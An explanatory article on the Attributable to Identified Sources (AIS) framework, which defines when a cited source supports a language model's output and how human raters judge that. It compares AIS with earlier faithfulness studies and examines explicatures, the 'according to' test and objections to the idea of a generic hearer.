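# Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS): a human test of whether a source supports what a language model says

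## Why a common test of source support was needed

Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) defines when a source supports a machine-written statement and gives human raters a procedure for applying that definition. Researchers at Google developed it, and *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account. Natural language generation covers any software that writes text, such as answers to questions, summaries of articles and captions for tables. A statement has the AIS property, whether or not it is true, if a reader can understand it in its context and the source supplied with it supports everything in it.

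Rashkin and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks what Harrison's first solo album was, and the system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", from November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25 and adds that it was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles.

Suppose the system also supplies a web page as its source. To check "he was 25 years old" against that page, a person first has to work out who "he" is and at what date he was 25, which the sentence doesn't state. The page may give only Harrison's date of birth, not his age. The checker would then have to calculate his age using the release date from earlier in the conversation, and two careful people could disagree on whether that counts as support. The remark about the Beatles needs separate evidence, so someone must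 also decide whether the reply gets one verdict or two. A checker who already knows Harrison's age might also approve the answer without finding it on the page.

Researchers had worked on such questions for some years, under several names. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as a stretch of generated text that the input document does not support. Faithfulness is the opposite, consistency with the source document. Grounding means having a system write from a particular document or table. But researchers used terms loosely. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists "faithfulness", "factual errors" and "factual consistency" as terms that different summarisation papers use for the same phenomenon.

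The standard automatic scores were little help. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person, and a summary can share many words with a good one and still be wrong. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary had "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" elected as mayor, yet it scored higher on shared single words than two of the four other machine summaries. Over the whole study, that score correlated only weakly with human judgements of faithfulness, at about 0.2. A classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another did better, but its correlation was still only moderate, at 0.43. Researchers therefore had to rely on human raters, and each group designed its own rating task.

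### Earlier human evaluations

Rashkin and colleagues compare their design with four others. Maynez and colleagues had three trained raters mark words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, showed each summary sentence separately to five crowd workers. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected three ratings for each of 4,942 sentences from 2,250 summaries. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DialFact*, provided 22,245 conversational responses to check against Wikipedia. In the last column of the table, the two kappas and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

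| Study | Unit that raters judge | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Any span of words | Faithful; intrinsic hallucination (distorts material in the article); extrinsic hallucination (brings in material from outside it) | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Durmus and colleagues | One sentence | Nonsensical or makes sense; then faithful or unfaithful; if unfaithful, absent from the source or in conflict with it | 70% to 95% of raters side with the majority on faithfulness |
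| Pagnoni and colleagues | One sentence, read within its summary | Factual or not; if not, one or more of seven error types | Fleiss' kappa 0.58; 91% side with the majority; Cohen's kappa 0.86 against an expert |
| Gupta and colleagues | Whole response | Verifiable or not; then supported, refuted or not enough information | Krippendorff's alpha 0.68 (human-written) and 0.58 (machine-made); 0.49 for verifiable or not |
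| Rashkin and colleagues | Whole output | Understandable or not; then fully supported or not | Krippendorff's alpha, share of rater pairs that agree, and others |

The amount of text judged at once affects both which errors raters can catch and what the resulting percentage means. Marking individual words shows exactly where a summary goes wrong. But some errors lie in how sentences connect, so Pagnoni and colleagues showed raters each sentence inside its summary. In their example, a summary's first sentence is about an Ebola vaccine and its second begins "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to. Rashkin and colleagues went further and asked for one verdict on the whole output, because two passages that the source supports separately can together imply something it does not support, such as the wrong order of events. Scoring whole outputs is also stricter. If 90% of sentences are sound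 and errors fall independently, only about 73% of three-sentence summaries are free of error, so the same system could score 90% by sentence and 73% by summary.

Differences in the labels have a similar effect. Pagnoni and colleagues count a sentence too garbled to understand as a factual error, because nobody can verify it against the article. Durmus and colleagues remove such sentences before they ask about faithfulness. The same system would therefore get a higher error rate under the first scheme, even though it represents its sources equally well under both.

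Instructions differed most on the use of outside knowledge. Durmus and colleagues told their workers to "avoid using general knowledge" and to mark as unfaithful anything that the source did not express. Gupta and colleagues told theirs to search Wikipedia if the evidence they had was not enough. In the Harrison conversation, given a page that lacks his age, workers following the first instruction would mark the reply as unfaithful, while those following the second could look up his date of birth and mark it as supported.

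The agreement statistics are also hard to compare. In the FRANK study, the same set of yes-or-no ratings gives 91% by one measure and 0.58 by another. Pagnoni and colleagues compare their 91% with an average of 76.7% for Durmus and colleagues, but part of that gap comes from the number of raters. When three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least 67% of them must be in the majority, while with five people the minimum is 60%. Rashkin and colleagues conclude that the numbers from these studies cannot be compared like for like. By their count, only two of the four studies, those by Durmus and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, had released complete instructions for raters, which limits what others could repeat.

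### What AIS added

AIS asks its two questions in the same order as Durmus and colleagues did, but changes what the first question is about. Durmus and colleagues first asked whether a sentence makes sense, without showing the source, and only then whether it is faithful to the source. They did this because workers in a pilot study could not agree on sentences such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday".

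In the earlier design, workers saw only one sentence, and the guidelines told them to mark any incomplete sentence as nonsensical. If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with just "25 years old", the reply would have failed. "He was 25 years old" would presumably have passed, although a reader couldn't tell from it alone who "he" is. Rashkin and colleagues have raters read the reply together with the conversation before it, and define support in terms of the full claim the reply makes in that context, which they call its explicature. Both replies then make the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and raters look for that claim in the source. The two designs are much closer for summarisation, where there is no earlier conversation.

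Rashkin and colleagues also added a written definition that does not depend on the kind of text. They applied it to answers in conversation, news summaries and descriptions of tables, whereas each of the four earlier studies dealt with only one kind of task. They also added details of how they trained and audited the raters and how long the ratings took. AIS ratings are less detailed than those in the earlier studies, however, because raters do not record whether an unsupported claim conflicts with the source or is merely missing from it, and they do not sort errors into types. Rashkin and colleagues wanted a score for comparing systems, and they suggest a separate scheme for diagnosing the errors of one system.

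### Attribution and what it leaves out

Attribution in this sense is a relation between a statement and a source, and it is easy to confuse with truth. In one of the datasets that Rashkin and colleagues used, a person had answered a question about the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" by calling it a show tune from the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical *Carousel*. The source passage was about supporters of Liverpool Football Club, and it mentions the song, its composers and the musical, but not the year. Raters marked the answer as not attributable, even though it is correct.

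The rating does not depend on the quality of the source either, so whether a source deserves trust has to be judged with a different measure. If an authorised biography and an anonymous forum post both give Harrison's age as 25, they support the system's reply equally well. If the forum post gave his age as 52, a reply of "52" would be fully attributable to it.

Relevance is also separate from source support, and raters found it hard to set aside. One user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and the system replied with a list of bands at its forefront. Every name was in the source, so the reply counted as attributable even though it did not answer the question. Rashkin and colleagues report that people instinctively judge overall quality, and that the instructions needed several examples of what to ignore.

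A good rating also does not establish that the system used the source. As a check on their measure, Rashkin and colleagues trained versions of a language model called T5 to answer questions from the conversation alone, without the source document. Raters then compared the answers with that document and found about 15% both understandable and fully supported. Versions that received the document scored far higher, so the score does reflect use of the source on average. But it cannot show whether the system used the source for any single answer.

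Another option is to ask raters directly whether a statement is true, as Maynez and colleagues did in a separate second study. Raters judged each of the 1,869 summaries with at least one hallucination true or false, and could consult Wikipedia and Google Search. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 to 0.91, so truth verdicts can be reliable. But most of these summaries were plainly wrong, and even for the best system over 90% of the hallucinations were errors.

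A verdict on whether a claim is true is harder to interpret when it depends on what evidence a rater finds. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an inadequate search can miss relevant evidence in their procedure, so a label of "not enough information" may reflect the search more than the response. Their raters also had trouble telling facts from opinions, as with the claim that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time.

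Rashkin and colleagues avoid much of this by fixing the source in advance, so raters compare two texts without having to decide which authority to believe. The researchers accept that raters still inevitably draw on outside knowledge to make inferences, and that people who weigh evidence professionally, such as journalists and judges, often disagree legitimately.

Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may add background knowledge if it is correct, but they report that the field had no consensus on this. In their example, a summary dates the London mayoral election to 2016, which is correct but not in the article. AIS raters would reject that summary, just as they rejected a journalist's summary of a football story because it mentioned that Blackpool were bottom of the league and the article did not. This strict rule makes sense for a reader who wants to verify a statement using only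 the cited source, but it is less obviously right for one who just wants an informative summary. Rashkin and colleagues leave it to the users of AIS to decide how strict a given system needs to be.

Rashkin and colleagues call verification against a known source "a necessary but not sufficient step" in ensuring the quality of generated text. It is not sufficient because the source may be bad or the answer irrelevant. It is necessary for systems meant to pass on information from a source, but they note that strict attribution can work against other aims, such as friendly small talk.

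### Publication

Rashkin and colleagues posted the preprint on 23 December 2021. It covered three datasets, two for question answering in conversation and one for news summaries. A revision in 2022 added descriptions of tables. The journal version appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in December 2023, with further experiments on the design of the rating task. Its appendices contain the complete instructions to raters. The researchers also released the rated outputs, with the majority verdict of five raters on each and the number of raters who agreed with it. The release does not include the source texts, so anyone repeating the ratings has to fetch those from the original datasets.

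## What a statement says in its context

In the Harrison conversation, a reader has to know which claim the reply "he was 25 years old" makes before checking it against a source. Rashkin and colleagues identify the claim through a chain of definitions. They start with sentences that need almost no context, then convert all others into sentences of that kind.

AIS also uses a simplified setting in which two people who know nothing about each other exchange text, and the time is the only fact outside the text that can affect its meaning.

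### Standalone propositions

A standalone proposition is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time of reading, written t. Rashkin and colleagues try this out on four sentences:

- "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released."
- "He was 25 years old."
- "George Harrison was 25 years old."
- "George Harrison died over 15 years ago."

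The sentence about the album qualifies. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because "he" could be anyone.

"George Harrison was 25 years old" identifies the man but still fails because it doesn't specify when he was 25. Knowing that someone reads the sentence in December 2021 doesn't help, since the past tense only places that time somewhere earlier. In the preprint, Rashkin and colleagues attribute the failure to missing "details of historical context", while the journal version refers more precisely to a missing point in time. The verdict depends on what a speaker would be trying to say. The sentence could be read as complete if it meant that Harrison was 25 at some point in his life, but hardly anyone would say it to convey that.

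"George Harrison died over 15 years ago" contains no date either, but "ago" counts back from the time of reading. Harrison died on 29 November 2001, so the sentence is false for someone who reads it in 2010 and true for someone who reads it in 2021. Both readers know exactly what it claims, which is all the definition requires. The definition has to include the time t because a source can support this sentence on one date and not on another.

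Even a standalone proposition takes some inference to understand. A reader of the sentence about the album must work out that "his" refers to Harrison. Rashkin and colleagues point out that this draws on common sense and cultural knowledge, such as that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums.

### From a sentence to its explicature

Most replies in a conversation aren't standalone. To handle them, Rashkin and colleagues first define an utterance as one or more sentences that the user or the system produces in a turn. Their "sentences" include questions, commands, exclamations and fragments such as "25 years old".

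The linguistic context of a sentence is every sentence before it, in order, and who produced each one. If the system gives Harrison's age in one sentence and adds the remark about the Beatles in a second, the context of the second sentence includes both of the user's questions, the system's earlier answer and the sentence about his age. A news summary has no user turns, so its first sentence has an empty linguistic context.

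The full context, c, is the linguistic context plus the time t. An explicature of a sentence x in context c is a paraphrase that meets two conditions:

1. A reader who knows t but has seen none of the preceding conversation can understand it.
2. Read in that way, it has the same truth conditions as x has in c, meaning that it is true in exactly the same circumstances.

"He was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' came out" breaks the first condition because "he" is unexplained. "George Harrison was in his twenties when 'Wonderwall Music' came out" is easy to understand but breaks the second, since it would also be true if he had been 24.

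E(c, x) is the set of all paraphrases that meet both conditions. It is a set because the same claim can be worded in different ways. For example, "George Harrison's age when 'Wonderwall Music' came out was 25" is as acceptable as the usual version. Because all the members mean the same thing, Rashkin and colleagues let any one of them represent the set and speak of "the" explicature.

If the truth-conditional meaning of a sentence x in its context c is unclear, x is uninterpretable and E(c, x) = NULL. This formal definition of interpretability doesn't specify to whom the meaning must be clear. In practice, a panel of raters decides whether it is clear.

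Rashkin and colleagues apply these definitions to seven examples from the Harrison conversation. In the table, all the sentences except the last come from replies to the user's question about his age.

| Sentence | Explicature | Can it have the AIS property? |
|---|---|---|
| "25 years old" | George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" came out | Yes |
| "he was 25 years old" | The same | Yes |
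| "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles" | "Wonderwall Music" was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles | Yes |
| "the band was The Beatles" | NULL | No |
| "it was 25" | NULL | No |
| "Have you heard that album?" | Have you heard the album "Wonderwall Music"? | No |
| "how old was he when it was released?" (the user's question) | How old was George Harrison when "Wonderwall Music" came out? | No |

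Rashkin and colleagues describe direct answers like "25 years old", which has no subject or verb, as frequent and important.

"The band was The Beatles" is uninterpretable because nobody had mentioned a band. The verdict on "it was 25" is more debatable. The question was about a "he", so "it" doesn't fit, and Rashkin and colleagues consider "25" too ambiguous to be read as a person's age. In everyday conversation, though, most people would probably take it as a clumsy answer. The instructions to raters are more lenient in a similar case. A user asks who plays Doug and Julie in the soap opera *Days of Our Lives*, and the system replies, "he is played by Bill Hayes". Under the instructions, this counts as a claim about Doug, even though the question was also about Julie. The formal definition doesn't specify how much a reader may correct such mismatches.

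Questions can have explicatures, since a reader can know exactly what a question means, but they can't have the AIS property. The full definition requires the explicature to be a standalone proposition, and "According to this page, have you heard the album?" makes no sense. Rashkin and colleagues leave questions to later work, but suggest that raters could either skip them and judge only the surrounding statements, or check what they presuppose. For example, "Have you heard the album Harrison released in 1968?" presupposes that he released an album that year, which a source could support. AIS doesn't cover commands or requests either.

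### Single sentences and whole replies

The formal definition applies to one sentence at a time, but the raters in the studies judged whole replies. If a source gives Harrison's age but has nothing on the other Beatles' solo albums, one sentence of the two-sentence reply is supported and the other isn't, so the reply fails when judged as a whole.

Rashkin and colleagues consider it legitimate to judge either individual sentences or whole utterances, and leave the choice to whoever uses AIS. A single verdict on the whole utterance is simpler and doesn't require splitting the text into sentences, but it gives less detail. They expect that extending the definitions to whole utterances would be "relatively straightforward", though they don't write the extension out.

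Extending the definition of AIS to whole replies would require some further decisions, as at least one of the paper's own examples shows. In the reply "He was 25 years old. Have you heard that album?", a source can support the statement, but the question can't have the AIS property at all. This causes no trouble if raters judge each sentence separately. To judge the whole reply, someone has to decide whether the question disqualifies it or should be ignored. An extended definition would also have to cover claims that arise only from the combination of sentences, such as the order of events, which were a reason for rating whole outputs.

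### Short answers depend on the question

The instructions illustrate explicatures with another *Days of Our Lives* question, about which network the show is on. The answers "The show is on NBC" and "NBC" both have the paraphrase "days of our lives is on NBC". The one-word answer takes nearly all its content from the question.

As a side effect, raters can ignore whether a reply is relevant, as they are supposed to, only when it is a full sentence. If it is a fragment, they have to consider the question, because the question contains most of the claim.

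In one conversation from the studies, a user asks where John Adams practised law and the system answers "harvard". The explicature is that John Adams practised law at Harvard. The source passage for the next turn says that Adams read law under James Putnam, a lawyer in Worcester, and earned a degree from Harvard. That passage wouldn't support the answer "harvard", even though the word appears in it. "John Adams earned a degree from Harvard" could pass, although it doesn't answer the question. The list of British Invasion bands also passed as a full sentence that didn't address the user's question.

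Some other fragments fail before raters look at the source. When a user asked how the members of the band the Wildhearts had met, one model answered "ginger", and raters marked the reply as uninterpretable. Even when read as an answer to the question, the word makes no clear claim.

A fragment can also repeat a user's mistake. The user in the Adams conversation went on to ask what happened after Adams practised law at Harvard. The system replied with a full sentence, saying that in 1756 John Adams began reading law under James Putnam. That can be true whatever he had done before. The fragment "reading law under James Putnam" would arguably imply that he did so after practising at Harvard, which the passage doesn't support. Two systems with the same information could therefore get different scores because one answers in full sentences and the other in fragments.

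### Where the idea comes from

The term "explicature" comes from pragmatics, the study of how people work out what a speaker means from the words they hear. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence says from its implicatures, the things a speaker suggests without saying. Later theorists argued that what a speaker says explicitly also depends heavily on context, and they called that content the explicature. Rashkin and colleagues cite a 1988 chapter by the linguist Robyn Carston and an overview by Wilson and Sperber (2004) for this idea.

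Wilson and Sperber give the example of Peter, who asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her. Mary replies, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter has to work out that "he" is John and that "the bank" is a financial institution, not a riverbank. The explicature is that John forgot to go to the bank in this sense. Peter also concludes that this is why John couldn't repay Mary, which is an implicature. In Wilson and Sperber's account, he works out both together, because he expects Mary to explain the unpaid debt and that leads him to the right sense of "bank".

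Wilson and Sperber also include refinements of ordinary words in the explicit content of a statement, its explicature. Peter will assume that Mary means a bank that serves private customers like John, not the World Bank, and that John would have gone there to withdraw money, not to rob it. The AIS examples fill in pronouns, missing parts of sentences and points in time, without refining the meanings of ordinary words.

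Decontextualization, which means rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning but can be understood without its context, is a closer model for the AIS definition. *Get the gist?* (2023) traces the term to Parikh and colleagues (2020) and credits Choi, Palomaki and colleagues with refining the concept in *Decontextualization* (2021). Three of the researchers on that paper later worked on AIS. The AIS definition has the same two conditions as the one in *Decontextualization*, but it adds the time t to the notation and explicitly allows questions.

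Choi and colleagues deliberately exclude implicatures from what a rewrite must state. In their example, Susan asks whether Croatia's football team has ever won the World Cup, and Jon answers, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". A valid rewrite has to name the team and the tournament, but it doesn't have to add the implicature that Croatia has never won, even though this is what Susan wanted to know.

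AIS follows them in comparing only truth-conditional meaning, so a reply could be fully supported under the formal definition and still suggest something that the source does not. In practice, Rashkin and colleagues are stricter and count a reply as not fully attributable if its wording is misleading or it omits important context. This can exclude some replies that make false suggestions.

### Disputed paraphrases

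The definition assumes that a sentence in context has one meaning, even if that meaning can be worded in many ways. Work on decontextualization gives some idea of how far people agree on that meaning. Choi and colleagues assigned five annotators to each Wikipedia sentence in their evaluation data. Agreement on whether a sentence could be rewritten to stand alone was low, with a kappa of 0.30 for crowd workers and 0.51 for the researchers. The crowd workers gave the same answer 85% of the time, but about nine in ten sentences could be rewritten, so much of that agreement could come from chance.

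The rewrites also varied, and only about a third of individual edits matched an edit by another annotator. But when four of the researchers checked 100 rewrites, they judged 89% correct in content, so much of the variation must have been in wording. E(c, x) is a set, so it allows for this kind of variation.

Some rewrites differ in what they claim, however. In a sentence from the data about where "the competition" took place, one annotator replaced that phrase with "American Baking Competition", and another also added that it was a reality television series. Choi and colleagues allow such additions because they help the reader. In an AIS rating, the addition would be a new claim that needs support, so an explicature has to leave it out.

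The Harrison example has a similar problem. The system had given November 1968 as the release date, so one could spell out its next reply as "George Harrison was 25 when 'Wonderwall Music' came out" or as "George Harrison was 25 in November 1968". A page with only his date of birth supports the version with the month, by simple arithmetic, but not the version with the album. One version can also be true when the other is false. In their list of examples, Rashkin and colleagues have the system give the release date as July 2006. Harrison was 25 when the album came out, but by July 2006 he had been dead for more than four years. Rashkin and colleagues use the version with the album throughout, and the definition gives no method for choosing between readings that aren't equivalent.

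Borg (2015), in *Exploding explicatures*, objects more generally, arguing that theorists define explicatures in several ways that need not pick out the same content: as a development of the sentence's linguistic form, as what speakers or hearers have in mind, and as what the public would hold the speaker to have asserted. In one of her examples, someone says they can't afford dinner at a restaurant called La Cantina, and a companion replies, "I have money." Sperber and Wilson interpret the reply as an explicit claim to have a fairly large amount of money. Borg thinks it is just as reasonable to interpret the explicit claim as "I have enough money to pay for dinner at La Cantina". A bank statement might support one of these readings but not the other.

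Carston proposed testing such cases by putting the sentence inside a larger one, for instance after "if", and checking whether the disputed element still affects the truth of the whole. If Jill drank five beers and drove home, she can be arrested for drunk driving, but not if she drove home and then drank them. By this test, the order of events is part of the explicit claim. Borg replies that the test counts too much as explicit, because sarcasm also survives inside an "if" clause and few people would call a sarcastic meaning explicit.

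Her objection is a bigger problem for a general theory of communication than for AIS. A rating procedure doesn't need one concept to play all those roles, as long as the raters' readings lead to the same verdict. Working out who "he" is in the Harrison conversation is also much less contentious than deciding how much money "money" means. Still, raters answer only yes or no in the final task, so when a panel splits, you can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the raters disagreed about the source or had different claims in mind.

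### Limits on the context

AIS limits context to text and time, which excludes much of what people normally rely on. For example, people usually take "It's raining", a sentence Borg discusses, to be about the speaker's location. Choi and colleagues assume that a sentence keeps its geographical and cultural setting as well as its time, so "It's raining" would need no rewriting under their definition. Under AIS, strictly speaking, its meaning is unclear unless someone has mentioned a place.

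The missing cultural setting affects real ratings. One journalist wrote in a summary that Daniel Andersson, the 42-year-old kit man of the Swedish club Helsingborg, "kept a clean sheet" as an emergency goalkeeper. Raters marked the summary as uninterpretable. Rashkin and colleagues comment that the journalist probably expected readers to know football and which matches were on that day, and that other raters might have understood the summary.

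"Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models" limits the context on purpose and acknowledges that real exchanges may involve more than text or continue over several sessions. It advises raters to keep the idea of explicature in mind and resolve both explicit references and "implicit topics available to the communicators". This advice is sensible, but following it requires information that the formal definition does not include.

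They also suggest that decontextualization software might help raters. In 2021, two of the researchers on *Decontextualization* judged 67.5% of their best model's rewrites to be sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of those by human annotators. That model needed thousands of training examples, whereas *Get the gist?* explores using large language models with only a few.

The definition of linguistic context also excludes anything that comes after the sentence. Suppose a system opens a conversation with "It came out in November 1968. 'Wonderwall Music' was George Harrison's first solo album." A reader can tell what "it" means from the second sentence, but under the formal definition the first sentence is uninterpretable. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that including later sentences of the same utterance would be "equally plausible". The exclusion matters little when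 raters see the whole reply and give one verdict on it, but it would affect anyone who applied the definition strictly to each sentence.

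## The "according to" test and the generic hearer

Once a reader has worked out what a reply claims, they can check whether the source supports it. Rashkin and colleagues define support with a test that requires no background in linguistics. The reader puts "according to" and the source in front of the claim and judges whether the resulting sentence is accurate. In the Harrison conversation, the sentence could be "According to this Wikipedia paragraph, George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' came out."

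### The full definition

A sentence s in a context c has the AIS property if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. Along with s, the system supplies P, a set of parts of a larger corpus K.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context, so E(c, s) is not NULL.
3. Its explicature E(c, s), the paraphrase that spells out what it claims, is a standalone proposition.
4. The explicature, read at time t, is attributable to P.

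Condition 4 depends on a further definition. The explicature is attributable to P if and only if a generic hearer will, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm the statement "According to P, E(c, s)". For a sentence that already stands alone, the statement is "According to P, s".

The corpus K is everything the system could cite, and P is the part it cites. In the worked example, K is all of Wikipedia and P is a single paragraph about Harrison. K could also be a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things, and P would then be some of those links. The time t is noon on 21 December 2021. It matters for sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", but not for Harrison's age in 1968.

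Under Condition 1, a true and well-documented statement fails if the system attaches no source or attaches the wrong paragraph, even if the right one is elsewhere in K. The definition doesn't limit the size of P, so a system could attach a whole book and leave the hearer to find the relevant page, although Rashkin and colleagues write in their introduction that they want evidence to be "sufficient and concise".

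Strictly speaking, condition 2 is redundant, because NULL is not a standalone proposition and so would fail condition 3. It is useful in practice because it corresponds to a separate question for raters.

### Two worked cases

The Harrison paragraph gives two dates in brackets after his name, 25 February 1943 and 29 November 2001. It describes him as an English musician and gives November 1968 as the release date of his debut solo album, "Wonderwall Music", but doesn't give his age at the time.

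In the other example, the source gives running times of 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the full running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy is 558 minutes.

Rashkin and colleagues mention several of the inferences in this table. The others are also necessary, though most readers would make them without noticing.

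| Claim | What the hearer has to supply | Where hearers could part |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison was 25 | The dates in brackets are those of his birth and death | Only if someone doesn't know this convention |
| Harrison was 25 | "His album" means Harrison's album | Only if someone insists on an explicit link |
| Harrison was 25 | 1968 − 1943 = 25, and his birthday in February came before November | If someone accepts only what the text states outright |
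| The trilogy lasts 558 minutes | The trilogy consists of these three films | If someone doesn't know the films, or knows them but won't add a fact from outside the source |
| The trilogy lasts 558 minutes | "Theatrical edition", which the source attaches only to the first film, applies to all three | If someone thinks the other two figures could be for different editions |
| The trilogy lasts 558 minutes | The "full" running time in the claim also refers to theatrical editions | If someone takes "full" to mean the longest version |
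| The trilogy lasts 558 minutes | The running time of a trilogy is the sum of its parts, and 178 + 179 + 201 = 558 | If someone accepts only what the text states outright |

Rashkin and colleagues think it is correct to affirm the claim about Harrison. They allow "certain forms of multi-hop reasoning", meaning inferences that combine several facts, and give arithmetic as an example, but don't specify which other forms count. For the trilogy, they list the difficulties but don't give a verdict.

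The trilogy claim is harder to judge than the Harrison claim, mainly because it requires a fact about the world that P doesn't contain. The Harrison claim requires only a calendar and ordinary English. The system could supply the missing fact by adding a sentence to P that lists the three films, but the meaning of "full" would still be unclear because the ambiguity is in the claim rather than the source.

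### Comparison with other standards

In formal logic, one text entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Once the hearer has settled what the words mean, the Harrison claim meets this standard, because a person born on 25 February 1943 must have been 25 throughout November 1968. The trilogy claim doesn't, because the filmmakers could have made a different set of films under that title.

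Strict entailment would therefore reject some claims that many people would accept. It would also allow claims that nobody would accept when a source contradicts itself. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018), which reviews the philosophical problems of saying when one text supports another, points out that a contradiction strictly implies everything, since no situation makes it true. If a web page gave two different ages for Harrison on the same day, it would logically entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas, but no sensible hearer would affirm "According to this page, El Paso is the capital of Texas."

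Logic also places no limit on the length of an inference. Korman and colleagues give the example of the theorem that every non-prime integer above 1 is a unique product of primes. It follows from the standard axioms of set theory through a very long proof, in which each step can be obvious from the one before. Someone who searched for the theorem and found only a list of the axioms would still not have an answer. So textual support can hold at every step of a chain but fail over the whole chain. The AIS definition doesn't set a maximum number of steps, but a hearer's confidence would usually fall as the chain gets longer. A hearer who was 95% sure of each of five independent steps should be only about 77% sure of all five.

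Researchers in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, use a looser standard. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, from a series of competitions for software that does this, restates the usual definition that a text T entails a hypothesis H if, "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The definition assumes that readers share common background knowledge, so the trilogy claim would probably pass.

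Some of Korman and colleagues' counterexamples to this definition also show what "according to" adds. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer that they are reading something, but the sentence isn't about that. Anyone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets would infer that he most likely lost, but "According to this text, John lost the raffle" misreports the text. The "according to" test correctly rejects both inferences, because the hearer has to affirm a report of the source and not just a likely conclusion.

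Korman and colleagues propose that T entails H if a typical reader of T would be justified in inferring H from it. This definition is closer to AIS but perhaps still looser. They argue that "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles doesn't have an extreme fear of bathing. The inference is reasonable, but many people would hesitate to say "According to this text, Charles has no fear of bathing," because "according to" tends to imply that the source's writer stands behind the claim.

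The two standards could also differ on what a source merely suggests. "Most of the passengers in the crash survived" strongly suggests that some died, and Korman and colleagues count this as entailment. The AIS definition covers how to interpret the system's sentence, but not whether a source's suggestions count as part of its content, so a cautious hearer could refuse to affirm "According to the article, some passengers died."

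Researchers have long disagreed about how much freedom to give readers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), recount that Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 for a more precise definition of entailment, with limits on the use of world knowledge. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should be natural for untrained people and that software should model the inferences they make in practice. Most later datasets followed Manning's approach. AIS combines the two approaches by using the everyday phrase "according to" and giving raters long instructions on how to apply it.

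### The journalist's standard

The instructions also tell raters to understand "accurate representation" roughly as a journalist would. They quote the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network, which advises journalists to "consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation". Rashkin and colleagues adapt this for documents by asking raters to imagine they wrote the source and decide whether they would consider the reply accurate.

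The journalist's standard can be more lenient than the "according to" test about gaps in a source, because an author knows things that aren't on the page. The person who compiled the running times knows whether all three were for theatrical editions and could approve the total of 558 minutes, while a reader would have to assume they were. The standard can also be stricter about emphasis, because an author may object to a paraphrase that is literally correct but gives a misleading impression.

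For journalists, too, a source's agreement is only a guide. The *Ethics Guide* (2022) of WBUR, a public radio station in Boston, gives the same advice about agreement but adds that sources "may sometimes parse their words even though we accurately capture their meaning". An interviewee may therefore reject a fair paraphrase. The AIS instructions end their quotation before any such caveat, so a rater who took them literally could treat an imagined author's disagreement as decisive, even though WBUR doesn't treat a real source's disagreement that way.

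### Objections to the generic hearer

Under the definition, support depends on what a generic hearer would affirm, but every actual rater has particular knowledge and habits of reading. So it seems that no rater's answer can settle whether a statement is attributable, and that no study observes exactly the property AIS defines.

Rashkin and colleagues accept the premises. In the journal version, they added directly below the definition that the hearer is "a theoretical idealization, for convenience". In practice, they sample from a pool of raters, who may differ in what they know and in how strictly they apply the test. They had already conceded more briefly in the preprint that differences in cultural background and domain expertise would influence real judgements, and that this was to some extent inherent in using people.

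A large enough panel tends to cancel out individual quirks, but not anything the whole pool has in common. The raters in these studies were a team of nine in Hyderabad, India. If none of them followed football, asking more people like them wouldn't have changed the verdict on the kit man who "kept a clean sheet". The definition therefore needs to say which population the generic hearer belongs to, and it doesn't.

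#### The level of confidence

The definition refers to "a chosen level of confidence" but leaves open who chooses the level and what it should be. A higher level excludes statements that a lower one admits. The definition therefore describes a different property at each level, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing the level.

It is also unclear what the hearer has to be confident about. Suppose the Harrison paragraph gave the album's release date only as 1968. Harrison turned 25 on 25 February, so he was 25 for 311 of that year's 366 days. If every date that year were equally likely, a hearer could be 85% confident that he was 25 when the album came out. The claim would pass if the chosen confidence level were 80% and fail if it were 90%.

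The raffle example counts against this way of understanding confidence. A hearer can be 99.9999% confident that John lost, but it is still wrong to say that he lost according to the text. The confidence must therefore be about whether the source, fairly read, supports the claim. On this reading, a hearer could be quite sure that the answer is no in the altered Harrison case, because the paragraph doesn't establish his age. Doubts about a name or an ambiguous phrase are different, because they concern what the source means.

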